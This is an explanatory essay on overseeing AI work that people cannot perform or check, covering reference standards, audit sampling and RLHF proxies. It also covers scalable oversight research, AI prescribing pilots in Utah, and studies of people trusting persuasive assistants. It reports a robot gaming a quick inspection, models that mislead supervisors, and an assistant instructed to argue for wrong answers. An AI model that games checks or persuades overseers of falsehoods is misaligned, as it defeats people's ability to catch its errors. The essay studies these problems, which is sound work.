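# Delegating tasks that people can neither perform nor check: oversight without a reference standard

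## Doing a task, checking it, and having something to check it against

People who delegate a task must then decide whether to accept the result. A manager decides whether to approve an engineer's drawings, a patient whether to follow a doctor's advice, and a programmer whether to merge code that an AI system wrote. Making this decision is called oversight, and the person or group that makes it is the overseer. Usually the overseer has some way of telling good work from bad, such as an answer key or enough skill to redo part of the work. Without one, a wrong result can look the same as a right one. AI systems make this situation more common because they are easy to ask and give fluent answers to questions that the person asking could not answer.

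### Performing and judging

Performing a task and judging its result are separate abilities, and a person can have either one without the other.

| | Can judge the result | Cannot judge the result |
|---|---|---|
| **Can perform the task** | Adding up a restaurant bill | Inventing a secret code (anyone can make one up, but few people can tell whether it is secure) |
| **Cannot perform the task** | Solving a very hard Sudoku | Working out how five prescription drugs interact, for someone with no medical training |

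Solving a hard Sudoku can take hours of trial and error. A patient child can check a finished one in a few minutes by confirming that each row, column and box contains the digits 1 to 9 once and that the printed clues are unchanged. So someone who has never solved a hard Sudoku can give one to a computer and still be certain whether its answer is correct.

Many tasks are easier to check than to do. Jan Leike, who researches how to make AI systems behave as people intend, treats it as a general principle that evaluating is easier than producing. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) gives the examples of spectators who can tell who is winning a match they could never play in and shoppers who can choose between smartphones they could never build. Computer science has a formal version of this idea. Roughly, P is the class of problems a computer can solve quickly, NP is the class whose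 solutions it can check quickly, and most computer scientists believe NP is larger.

Leike takes some exceptions from cryptography. Encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption, and signing your name is easier than telling whether a scribble is your signature. Someone in the audience pointed out that digital signatures are the opposite, because everyone can verify one but producing one without the secret key is very hard. Whether checking is easier therefore depends on the task, and an overseer has to find out for each one.

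The secret code in the table comes from the security writer Bruce Schneier's saying that anyone, from a clueless amateur to the best cryptographer, can create a cipher that they themselves cannot break. Schneier explains in *Schneier's Law* that the mistake is to treat your own failure to break the cipher as evidence that nobody can. The only real evidence of its strength is years of attack by the best cryptographers. An overseer can make the same mistake by reading through a piece of work, finding nothing wrong and concluding that nothing is wrong.

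Economists have long studied the cases in the bottom right corner of the table, because they include the work of doctors and car mechanics. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, use the term "credence goods" for goods and services where the expert knows more than the customer about the quality the customer needs. A car owner can tell that the car runs again, but may not know whether it needed the new part. The owner can sometimes make a partial check by asking for the old part back and looking at the defect.

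A task's place in the table also depends on who is asking. A clinical pharmacist can do the drug analysis and check someone else's. A layperson who asks a chatbot the same question may find the answer equally convincing whether or not it omits the dangerous pair of drugs.

### The reference standard

A reference standard is a trusted answer, measurement or judge that an overseer can compare a piece of work against. The term comes from medical testing. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a checklist for reporting how accurate a diagnostic test is, defines it as the best available method for establishing whether a patient has the condition. The checklist reserves "gold standard" for an error-free reference standard.

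A reference standard can take several forms. Sometimes a person already knows the answer, as a teacher does who set the exam. A measurement can settle the matter, as when a programmer runs the code or a pathologist looks at the tissue under a microscope. The standard can also be one expert's opinion or the agreement of several experts. Finally, an overseer with the right skills can redo the work and compare the results, as an auditor does with a sample of invoices.

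People who build AI systems often call the reference standard "ground truth". The term overstates how reliable the standard is, because somebody had to produce it and may have got it wrong. *The Estimand Framework in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* says that in most diagnostic studies nobody can establish the patient's condition with absolute certainty, so these studies can only show how well the test agrees with the reference standard.

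*Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) reviews 44 studies of AI systems that look for inflammation around the tip of a tooth's root. In 33 of them, the reference standard was a person's reading of the same image the AI system had seen, and in one more the standard was unclear. But ordinary dental X-rays miss most of the disease. In a study of human cadavers, a single digital X-ray showed 27% of the cases that microscope examination confirmed, while a three-dimensional scan showed 89%. When the X-ray does not show a lesion, the human reader and the AI system can both miss it, and the study then counts their shared mistake as agreement.

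Alkhattab and Bokhary work out how much this could matter. Let *H* be the share of real cases that the human reader finds, *A* the share of the reader's finds that the AI system also finds, and *F* the system's false alarm rate, meaning the share of images the reader called healthy that the system flags. If the system simply reproduces what the reader would have seen, then

share of real cases found = *A* × *H* + *F* × (1 − *H*).

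With *A* = 0.90, *H* = 0.27 and *F* = 0.02, that comes to 0.243 + 0.015, or about 26%. A system with a published detection rate of 90% would find roughly a quarter of the disease. This calculation is hypothetical and can't be used to correct the figures for real products, because a system might pick up signs that human readers overlook, or might share their blind spots even more closely than the formula assumes. Still, one commercial product family showed a similar gap in practice. It detected 92.3% of cases when the standard was two people reading the same X-rays, and 47.9% when the standard was three-dimensional scans that two specialists read blind. The two studies also differed in size, design and patients, so the choice of standard probably explains only part of the gap.

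### What the overseer does with it

The simplest use of a reference standard is to accept or reject a single piece of work. With many pieces, the overseer can also estimate how often the work is wrong and how good the checking is.

Suppose an AI system answers 200 questions and a reviewer approves or flags each answer. An answer key shows that 40 answers were wrong. The reviewer flagged 30 of those 40, a detection rate (or sensitivity) of 75% and a missed-error rate of 25%. The reviewer also flagged 16 of the 160 correct answers, a false alarm rate of 10%. Without the answer key, the reviewer would have 46 flagged answers and 154 approved ones, and nothing would distinguish the 10 wrong answers among those approved, called silent errors, from the correct ones. The reviewer couldn't calculate the detection rate either, because both numbers in that fraction, 30 and 40, are counts of wrong answers.

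Feedback for training is another use, and here human judgement often has to be the standard. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the method of the same name (RLHF), which begins with a language model that can follow users' questions. Developers show people two or more answers to the same prompt, record which one each person prefers, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. The language model then generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model towards answers that score well. The method suits questions that have no answer to look up. Lambert's example is a choice between two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, which he contrasts with asking who the president of the United States is. RLHF also takes advantage of the fact that people find it far easier to pick the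 better of two answers than to write a good one. But the preference is only a proxy, a signal that is easier to collect than a direct measure of what the developers want. People choose only among the answers they are shown, and Lambert notes that all of these may be incorrect. If people can't see the error, training rewards whatever looked right to them. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process, and when a program can verify the work, developers also train against the verified result.

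### Bainbridge's impossible task

The overseer's problem is older than language models. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about industrial plants, and sometimes aircraft cockpits, where a computer had taken over control and a human operator stayed on to watch it.

Bainbridge argues that a company installs automatic control because it can do the job better than the operator, but then asks the operator to monitor whether it is working properly. She finds two types of problem with this. One is that the operator has to know what correct behaviour looks like. In a batch process, where the readings should follow a particular path over time, that takes special training or special displays.

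The other problem is checking the decisions themselves. If engineers can specify a decision completely, a computer will make it faster than a person, take more factors into account and apply more exact criteria. The operator therefore can't check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. But if the company uses the computer because human judgement is not adequate for these decisions, it is unclear which of them to believe when the operator and the computer disagree. Bainbridge concludes that the operator has "an impossible task".

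That last step involves two separate obstacles. The first is speed, and a recording of the computer's decisions would help with it because someone could review them afterwards. The second is inadequate judgement, which more time with the recording would not fix. The two also affect the statistics of checking very differently.

Bainbridge treats attention as a separate difficulty. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour, so an alarm has to monitor the display instead. But then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Some version of this problem arises whenever one machine checks another.

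She advises that, where a person must monitor the details, the computer should make decisions using methods and criteria, and at a speed, that the operator can follow, even when this is not the most technically efficient way. Otherwise an operator who disagrees with the computer cannot trace back through its decisions to find where the disagreement starts. Her advice seems right about speed. It is less clear that it helps when human judgement was the weak point, since a method that the operator can follow and endorse at every step may turn out to be the same inferior human method.

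### Leike's yes-or-no question

Engineers could in principle test Bainbridge's computers against written rules, but a language model that drafts a legal argument or proposes a research plan has no such rulebook. Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reduces the overseer's problem in this setting to a yes-or-no judgement made without access to the true answer. The overseer might have to judge whether a statement is true, whether one reply is better than another, or whether a human came to harm at some point in a long series of actions by an AI agent. A true answer exists, but the overseer usually can't see it and has to rely on proxies. In the case of harm, the overseer could find out by letting the agent act and seeing whether anyone gets hurt, but no one wants to run that test.

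Leike admits that the problem looks impossible when stated this simply, because without true answers to compare against, it is unclear how anyone would know that a method of oversight was getting better. He replies that this statement leaves out some of what overseers have. People can supervise other tasks well, and AI systems can help with the checking. He wants to settle by experiment whether those resources are enough.

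Leike also describes many of these tasks as fuzzy, with perhaps no single correct answer, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a true answer exists but is hidden. Whether an agent harmed somebody is a matter of fact that a good enough investigation could in principle establish, but which of two replies is less offensive may not be a matter of fact at all. For that second kind of question, the overseer lacks an agreed criterion as well as an answer, and a better expert would not necessarily supply that criterion.

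In the 2023 talk, Leike drew a graph of AI progress against task difficulty. As AI improves, it can take on harder tasks, but the difficulty of the tasks that people can reliably evaluate does not increase with it. He expected RLHF to start failing around the point where AI systems can do tasks too hard for people to evaluate reliably. In January 2026, he still expected the worst of the problem to come later, writing in *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) that people could still read and understand what the models produced. Once they no longer can, he expects developers to be like someone trying to raise a score on a test that they can't look at and don't fully trust. He also reported that his colleagues at Anthropic had spent a good part of 2025 on hard, fuzzy tasks without making much progress, and that they did not really know why.

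## Work that is slow to check and work that cannot be checked

Bainbridge's operator had too little time and too little judgement. An overseer needs to know which is the problem, because the remedies differ. One way to find out is to ask whether the overseer could judge the result correctly with unlimited time. If so, the work is slow to check; otherwise, that overseer cannot check it.

Suppose an AI system sorts 40,000 invoices into tax categories and an accountant can judge any one of them in a minute. The accountant could check them all in about four months of full-time work. But the layperson who asked a chatbot about five prescription drugs could not tell whether its answer left out a dangerous pair, no matter how long they spent rereading it.

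Extra time can make people more confident without making them more accurate. The inventor of a weak cipher, for example, may spend years failing to break it and grow more confident that it is secure. So overseers can't tell whether they would check work correctly with more time from how sure they would feel. A better way is to give people tasks with known answers, with and without a time limit, and see whether the extra time brings them close to a perfect score.

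The "unlimited time" test is only useful if we treat the overseer's skills as roughly fixed, because a layperson given ten years could train as a pharmacist. Paying a pharmacist also turns the drug question into slow work, provided the layperson can tell a competent pharmacist from an incompetent one. Other work is slow to check because the outcome isn't known yet. A ten-year forecast can be checked after ten years, but that doesn't help someone who has to act on it this week.

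Many pieces of work include both kinds. In a long research report, the citations may be slow to check and the central argument impossible to check, so it makes sense to apply the test to each part separately.

### How "scalable oversight" changed its meaning

Scalable oversight is the study of how to supervise AI systems when human judgement is scarce. At different times, the term has covered work that is slow to check and work that people cannot check at all.

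*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) used the term "scalable oversight" for cases where people lack the time to check work fully. In its example, the designers of an office-cleaning robot might want it to maximise how happy the user would be after spending a few hours inspecting the result in detail. Nobody has a few hours for every training example, so the designers rely on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. A robot that sweeps the mess under the rug does well on the quick check but badly on the detailed inspection.

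Amodei and colleagues suggested training the robot on a few detailed inspections and many easily collected signals. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the program receives a score, called the reward, for each attempt. In the version they call semi-supervised, it receives the score for only a small share of its attempts, perhaps a random 10%, but the researchers still judge it on all of them. It therefore has to learn which of the easily collected signals predict the real score, and under what conditions. The program might also choose which attempts to have scored, so that the inspector's time goes to those it can learn most from.

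All of this assumes that the detailed inspection gives the right answer. The designers in this scenario know what they want, or can find out by asking a person, but they can't ask often.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. It cites the 2016 paper for the idea, but here the supervisors are short of knowledge. It considers models that know important things their supervisors do not, and models that try to mislead their supervisors.

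The older remedies, meant for work that is slow to check, don't carry over easily to work that people cannot check. If the inspector can't recognise a badly cleaned office, more inspections will only train the robot more thoroughly on the inspector's mistakes. So a report that a scalable oversight method worked is hard to interpret without knowing whether the people in the experiment lacked time or knowledge.

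### Other ways of sorting hard-to-verify work

Several recent writers have tried to say what makes a task hard to verify, and most of their lists mix the two problems.

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* proposes that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it. It lists five properties that help: people agree on what a good solution is, they can check a solution in seconds, they can check many at once, the check tracks real quality closely, and they can rank solutions from worse to better. A bigger budget can make up for slow checking, but it can't create agreement about what counts as good and may not improve a check that measures the wrong thing.

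*LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) sorts tasks by whether verifying an answer takes less work than producing it, and lists code, mathematics and web search among the tasks where it does. For web search, it suggests clicking on the link to see whether the page is real. That takes a second, but it only rules out an invented link. The user has to read the page to find out whether it supports the claim, and may be unable to tell whether the page is right.

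*Benchmarking Real Work* calls a task fuzzy if it is hard to evaluate, either because the goal is unclear or because the goal is clear but it is hard to tell whether anyone has achieved it. Leike's fuzzy tasks, described earlier, seem to include both kinds.

The most developed scheme comes from Carlsmith, in a 2025 essay on whether AI systems could take over alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. It divides research by how people evaluate it:

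- In "number-go-up" work, the main question is whether a precise measurement improved. An example is how well a language model predicts text from the internet.
- In "normal science", people ask whether an experiment was informative, whether a hypothesis fits the data and whether the mathematics is correct. These questions are less precise, but scientists have a good record of reaching agreement on them.
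- In "conceptual research", such as philosophy or speculation about the distant future, neither experiments nor formal proofs can carry most of the weight, and people mainly have to think about whether the argument is right. Here Carlsmith considers the record of agreement and clear progress much weaker.

Normal science succeeds because scientists can correct it with experiments and check its reasoning with formal methods. Fields with less of either have more trouble. For example, neuroscientists have limited experimental access to the brain, and economists often can't run controlled experiments.

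This division classifies fields, whereas the result of the unlimited-time test depends on the overseer. A physics paper is normal science, but most people could not check it however long they had. Carlsmith makes a similar point with string theory, a highly mathematical branch of physics. A giant team of ordinary online workers seems poorly equipped to evaluate a new result in it, even if someone splits the job into many small tasks and AI systems debate the relevant considerations for them. More workers would add time but little knowledge of physics. This is a thought experiment, and nobody has shown where such methods stop working, but it illustrates what "beyond checking" means for a group.

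The different sources of difficulty can be lined up against the test:

| Why the work is hard to check | Example | Would more time let the overseer judge it? |
|---|---|---|
| There is too much of it | 40,000 sorted invoices | Yes |
| The outcome arrives late | A venture capital investment | Yes, after some years |
| The overseer lacks the knowledge | Drug interactions, for a layperson | No, unless they learn the subject or find an expert they have good reason to trust |
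| Experts have no strong method | A new argument in philosophy | Unclear, since long debate often fails to produce agreement |
| Nobody agrees on the criterion | Which of two replies is less offensive | No, until someone settles the criterion |

### Checking capacity as the scarce resource

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that people's capacity to verify work will become the main limit on economic growth. As AI systems make tasks cheap to carry out, the main expense becomes checking whether the results can be trusted. They think this is why AI caught on first in chat, images and short pieces of code, where a person can judge the output in seconds.

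Their model compares the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying it. More computing power and more recorded knowledge bring the first cost down. For the second they propose, in words,

cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback delay ÷ expert's experience.

The feedback delay is the time until the truth about a result is known, which can range from milliseconds for an error that a compiler catches to years for a venture capital investment. The delay counts toward the cost of verification even if the expert spends little of it working, because the expert is responsible for any undetected error in the meantime. This cost is divided by the expert's experience, because an experienced expert can often predict how something will turn out without waiting. But experienced experts also charge more. If one expert has twice the experience of another and three times the wage, verification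 takes half as long but costs 50% more.

In their model, Catalini and colleagues count a task as verifiable when checking it costs less than someone is willing to pay. They expect the number of tasks that AI systems can do cheaply to grow faster than the number people can afford to verify. They call the tasks that AI can do cheaply but people can't afford to verify the "Runaway Risk Zone". A company may find it profitable to use unverified work in this zone, because it keeps the gains while other people bear part of the risk.

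This model mostly describes slow checking. Its formula includes a wage, a delay and a level of experience, but no error rate. In the model, a novice costs more or takes longer than an expert but reaches the same verdict. In reality, a novice may finish quickly, charge little and approve something wrong. Catalini and colleagues mention work whose verification is "structurally impossible", but their model groups it with work that is merely too expensive to verify. A larger budget for the same checkers would help only with the second kind.

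They also argue that people become experts by doing routine work as juniors, so if AI systems take over that work, fewer people will gain the experience that checking requires. Once its senior staff leave, an organisation could have nobody able to check work that those staff used to check slowly. This is a prediction from a theoretical model, and how quickly it happens, if it does, will depend on whether employers find other ways to train people.

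### Auditing a sample

When work is slow to check, the overseer can thoroughly check a random sample and work out how bad the rest could be.

Let *p* be the share of a large batch that is wrong, and suppose an auditor checks *n* randomly chosen items. The chance that all of them are correct is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is high, such a clean sample would be a surprising piece of luck. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which the chance of a clean sample falls to 5%:

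(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Items checked, none wrong | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Dividing 3 by the number of items gives nearly the same answers. If the true error rate were above the bound, a sample with no errors would occur less than one time in twenty.

The size of the batch hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. The accountant with 40,000 invoices could check 299 of them in about five hours, rather than all of them in four months, and, if all 299 were right, conclude that the error rate is probably below 1%. That still allows for up to 400 wrong invoices, and the sample doesn't show which ones. Finding a mistake raises the upper bound on the error rate. In a sample of 100, one error raises it from 3% to about 4.7%.

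The calculation holds only if the auditor chooses the items at random, since a sample of the items that look easiest would make the system seem more accurate than it is. The system also has to keep working the same way, because a sample without errors from March is weak evidence about a new version in April. The bound counts all errors equally, so if one invoice is worth more than the other 39,999 put together, the accountant should check it even if it isn't in the sample.

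Finally, the thorough check has to be accurate. If it finds only a share *s* of the errors and raises no false alarms, the upper bound on the error rate from a clean sample is multiplied by 1/*s*, so an auditor who doesn't know *s* can't state a bound. With 100 clean items and a detection rate of 30%, for example, the bound is almost 10% instead of 3%.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

A medical pilot in Utah also moves from checking everything to checking a sample. Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review) that the state had approved an AI system from Nolla Health to write initial prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review.

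According to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), two physicians independently approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. In the next stage, for up to 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions and a physician reviews every case afterwards. In the last stage, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the system refers to a clinician. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the last stage as a weekly review of a sample. Each move to the next stage requires written approval from the state, 95% agreement between the system and the physicians, and no serious adverse events.

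The audit formula shows roughly how much these thresholds can establish. If none of 500 patients has a serious adverse event, the 95% upper bound on the rate of such events is 0.6%, or about 1 in 170. For the agreement target, if physicians agree with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of disagreement could still be about 10%, twice the observed rate.

Once the last stage begins, each bad prescription that causes no visible trouble has a one in ten chance of being sampled for review. A month would have to include about 29 of them for the reviewers to have a 95% chance of seeing even one. This sampling rate may be reasonable for acne creams, because Nolla's system can only choose from treatments approved in advance, offers no oral medication, and doesn't treat severe acne. It would be much harder to defend if the system prescribed drugs that can kill.

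Acne prescriptions seem slow to check only because there are so many of them. A physician can judge one quickly, and the sampling removes the need to judge every patient's. Still, a reviewer who sees only the photographs and questionnaire that the AI system saw may miss the same things, as the readers of dental X-rays did. The pilot also gets weekly progress reports from patients. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* quotes the company's chief medical advisor, Zaid Fadul, as saying that patients who aren't getting results go to a clinician.

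Fadul is also on the physician team that oversees the pilot, so people close to the company do much of the checking. The state's contract, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), allows for outside auditors and statistical validation.

In an older Utah pilot, a company called Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's summary, a physician must verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before the system can act alone in that class, and reviewers then sample about 10%. Counting each class separately is sensible because a system could be reliable for one type of drug and poor for another, which a pooled sample could hide. With no errors in 250 renewals, the upper bound on the error rate for a class would be 1.2%. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside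 Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the system generally matched the physicians' judgement over the first five months, but the sample was small and the data came from Doctronic's own physicians. The state has begun an independent review.

### Why more sampling does not help with work beyond checking

If the reviewer can't be relied on to recognise an error, however long they look, the overseer can still count the items the reviewer flags. But that count depends on the reviewer as well as on the work.

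As before, *p* is the share of items that are wrong and *s* is the detection rate. Let *f* be the false alarm rate. The flagged items consist of wrong items that the reviewer caught and correct items that the reviewer flagged by mistake, so the flagged share *q* is

*q* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*.

Rearranging gives the error rate:

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

In the earlier example, the reviewer flagged 46 of 200 answers, or 23%, with a detection rate of 75% and a false alarm rate of 10%. The formula gives an error rate of 0.13 / 0.65 = 20%, which matches the 40 wrong answers in the key.

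Without a key, the overseer doesn't know *s* or *f*, and many different error rates can produce the same flagged share. Suppose a reviewer flags 10% of an AI system's answers. The share of errors left among the accepted answers is *p*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *q*), and the results depend entirely on what kind of reviewer this is:

| Detection rate *s* | False alarm rate *f* | Error rate *p* | Errors among accepted answers |
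|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 5.9% | 0.7% |
| 30% | 2% | 28.6% | 22% |
| Anything above 10% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In every row, the reviewer flags 1,000 of the 10,000 answers and approves the other 9,000. About 59 of the approved answers are wrong in the top row, and 2,000 are wrong in the middle row. In the bottom row, the AI system made no mistakes, so all 1,000 flags are false alarms. An overseer who sees only the flags can't tell these situations apart.

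Reviewing more answers makes *q* more precise. With 100 answers, a flagged share of 10% has a margin of error of about six percentage points. With 10,000 it is 0.6 points, and with a million it is 0.06. But even with *q* taken to be exactly 10%, as in the table, *p* ranges from zero to 28.6%, and it could be higher. If the reviewer flags wrong and correct answers equally often, *s* and *f* are the same, the formula divides by zero, and any error rate fits the data.

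Trends in the share of flagged answers are just as ambiguous. If an AI system gets 10% of its answers wrong, a reviewer who catches 90% of the errors and wrongly flags 2% of the correct answers will flag 10.8% of all answers. If a new version makes just as many errors, but they are more subtle and the reviewer catches only 30% of them, the flagged share falls to 4.8%, which would look like a big improvement.

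When work is slow to check, the overseer can thoroughly check a random sample of the answers. Comparing the thorough verdicts with the quick ones gives estimates of *s* and *f*, and the formula then gives *p*. The sample must include answers that the quick reviewer approved, because those contain all the errors the reviewer missed.

When work cannot be checked, the overseer has no thorough verdict to compare with the reviewer's. Asking the same reviewer to look again measures the reviewer's consistency, and someone who has never heard of a drug interaction will consistently miss it. Statisticians can sometimes get the missing information about *s* and *f* from the pattern of agreement among several checkers, but only under assumptions about how often those checkers make the same mistakes.

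### Lacking knowledge and lacking time in one experiment

Bowman and colleagues ran an experiment that included both problems. They tested whether people could get reliable answers from an unreliable AI assistant on questions too hard for them to answer alone. The experiment was a simplified form of sandwiching, in which non-experts oversee a model that is more capable than they are.

One set of questions came from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, many of them on specialised subjects. Participants working alone could not look anything up, so they were limited by what they already knew. The other set came from QuALITY, which tests understanding of short stories of about 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes to read a story that normally takes 15 to 30. Educated adults can answer these questions when they have time to read the story.

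Five people worked on each set. They answered 100 questions while chatting with the assistant, a 52-billion-parameter language model much weaker than current ones, and then answered a different 100 questions alone. They rated their confidence in each answer. Bowman and colleagues scored the participants individually and combined their answers in a vote that gave more weight to confident answers.

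The calibration error in the table below is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across five confidence levels, so lower is better. Participants chose among levels from 25% (a pure guess among four options) to 100%. If answers at the 80% level are right only 70% of the time, the gap at that level is 10 points.

| | MMLU accuracy | MMLU calibration error | QuALITY accuracy | QuALITY calibration error |
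|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 6 | 48.6% | 17 |
| People alone, voting | 66.0% | 10 | 50.0% | 15 |
| Model alone | 57.2% | 6 | 59.2% | 7 |
| Model alone, best of 20 reasoned attempts | 65.6% | 16 | 66.9% | 17 |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 12 | 76.8% | 7 |
| People with model, voting | 78.0% | 18 | 86.0% | 11 |
| Published estimates for experts | 90.0% | – | 93.5% | – |

People answered an estimated 93.5% of QuALITY questions correctly without a time limit and 48.6% with a five-minute limit, so QuALITY is slow to check. On MMLU, people working alone got only 57.2% even without a time limit. They would surely have done better with a library and a few weeks, so these questions were beyond them only under the rules of the experiment.

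With the assistant, people were much more accurate on both sets than either they or the model were alone. On MMLU, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80% while accuracy rose from 57% to 75%, so they went from slightly underconfident to somewhat overconfident. On QuALITY, confidence rose from 38% to 75% and accuracy from 49% to 77%, so people who had badly underrated their hurried guesses now had about the right amount of confidence.

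The participants' notes suggest a reason. On QuALITY they could ask the assistant for a quotation and then find it in the story. Even its paraphrases often included a distinctive term, such as "radium gun", that they could search for. The story was a reference standard, and the assistant helped them find the relevant part in time. On MMLU they had only the assistant. They asked it for definitions before asking for an answer, put each option to it as a separate true-or-false question, and restarted the conversation to see whether it would contradict itself. These methods can expose an inconsistent answer, but they would miss a false belief that the model holds consistently. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept false claims that sounded confident and plausible, because the participants knew too little about the subject to challenge them.

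The voting results also fit this explanation. On MMLU, voting added almost nine points without the assistant, presumably because different people knew different things, but fewer than three with it. On QuALITY, voting instead added about one point without the assistant and nine with it. Perhaps the people answering MMLU questions with the assistant made the same mistakes because they were all consulting the same model, though the experiment didn't test this directly.

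Even very confident answers were often wrong. The combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the MMLU questions, but only 81% of those answers were correct. An overseer relying on confidence would have accepted about 16 wrong answers. On QuALITY, the vote reached maximum confidence on 89 questions and was right on 88% of them.

The comparison between the two sets is only suggestive, because they differed in much more than whether people lacked time or knowledge, including the type of question and whether there was a text to consult. The samples were also small. Bowman and colleagues excluded one of the five participants from each group for scoring far higher alone than the others (84% on MMLU and 89% on the timed stories), leaving four in each. The experiment needs people who lack something the model can provide, but these exclusions made it harder to see cases where the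 assistant doesn't help. With 100 questions, a score of 78% has a margin of error of about eight points, so the difference between the two final votes could be chance.

The study is also a limited guide to work that cannot be checked, because participants saw the correct answer after each question. This probably taught them little about the subjects, since accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the assisted questions. But it let them learn which ways of questioning the assistant worked. Someone overseeing work that cannot be checked would have to choose a method, and decide when to trust it, without that feedback.

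## What people miss when they judge work beyond their ability

Bowman and colleagues' participants accepted plausible falsehoods when they had nothing to compare them with.

### Errors that clash with nothing

People usually notice an error because a result conflicts with what they expected. Someone who orders soup and a coffee and gets a bill for $310 knows the bill is wrong before adding anything up. The expectation can be much vaguer than the right answer. It might be a rough range, a rule that every right answer must obey (a probability can't be more than 1), or a memory that an earlier page said the opposite.

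The layperson with five prescriptions has a few expectations of this kind, but not enough. Five drugs make ten pairs, so if a chatbot goes through the pairs one by one and skips one, the layperson can notice by counting. But if the chatbot covers all ten and describes a dangerous pair as safe, the layperson won't notice the error, because nothing in the answer conflicts with what they know.

People who can't check a piece of work still have to judge it, so they rely on what they can see, such as fluent writing, a confident tone, tidy formatting and a list of references. This is reasonable with human authors, because someone who writes fluently about drug metabolism has usually studied it. A language model writes fluently about everything, so its fluency is much weaker evidence that it is right. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites studies in which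 users took ChatGPT's fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. Experienced programmers used different shortcuts, assuming that an AI agent would do what its plan described and that code which passed its tests was correct.

### Does finding an error require knowing the answer?

Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, argue that to find errors in much analytical work, a reviewer must already know the correct analysis or work it out independently. They write about policing, where an older kind of AI tool might produce a face match or a risk score. Developers can measure how often such a tool is wrong, and the officer adds knowledge of the wider case. A general-purpose model that summarises intelligence or writes a risk assessment takes over the officer's own analysis. A reviewer who already knows the correct analysis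 didn't need the model, and one who works it out has repeated the labour that the model was supposed to save. Relins and Birks conclude that a police force can't have both the full time savings and meaningful human oversight.

Reviewers can catch some errors in work they could not do themselves. They can find a misquoted witness by opening the witness statement, and they can spot two paragraphs that contradict each other without doing any analysis of their own. Omissions are much harder to catch. Suppose a summary of a 300-page case file leaves out the one neighbour who reported earlier threats. Every sentence in the summary may be true, and the reviewer will discover the omission only by reading the file.

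Relins and Birks also assume a reviewer who could do the analysis given time. An overseer who couldn't is worse off, because they can't repeat the work to check it.

### Experience without feedback

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether people learn from experience which AI systems to trust, even when they can't judge each answer. The researchers gave undergraduates 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, that were hard enough that the students got only about half right. Each student then discussed five of the questions with an assistant that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. In the fifth, it argued in every group against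 the student's answer to a question the student had been unsure about.

The table shows how many students switched to the assistant's answer in that fifth conversation. The first row comes from an experiment with 123 students and the second from one with 128.

| | Assistant had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students saw the correct answer after each conversation | 95% | 80% | 61% |
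| Students never saw the correct answers | 90% | 88% | 89% |

Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not change the assistant's influence on the students. They had some sense of the errors, because they later rated the always-right assistant as wrong less often than the other two, but they didn't act on it.

In a further experiment with 420 students, the assistant argued for the wrong answer on the last question, which was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence. Among students who talked with the assistant and got no feedback, 48% gave up their correct answer when the assistant had always been wrong until then, and 38% did when it had always been right, a difference that could be chance. Among those who got feedback, the figures were 21% and 67%. So feedback made students less likely to be misled by an assistant that had been wrong, but more likely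 to be misled by one that had been right.

Other students in this experiment saw only a one-line hint giving the assistant's answer, with no argument. Of these students, 17% switched, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation, which suggests that the argument caused much of the switching. Ordinary assistants aren't instructed to defend wrong answers, so these rates probably overstate how persuasive they are in everyday use. But the lack of feedback is realistic for work that people can't check.

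### What happens when developers train on these judgements

RLHF changes which errors a model makes, because training favours whatever people approved, including work with errors they missed. In the cases discussed so far, people's judgments did not affect which errors were there to catch.

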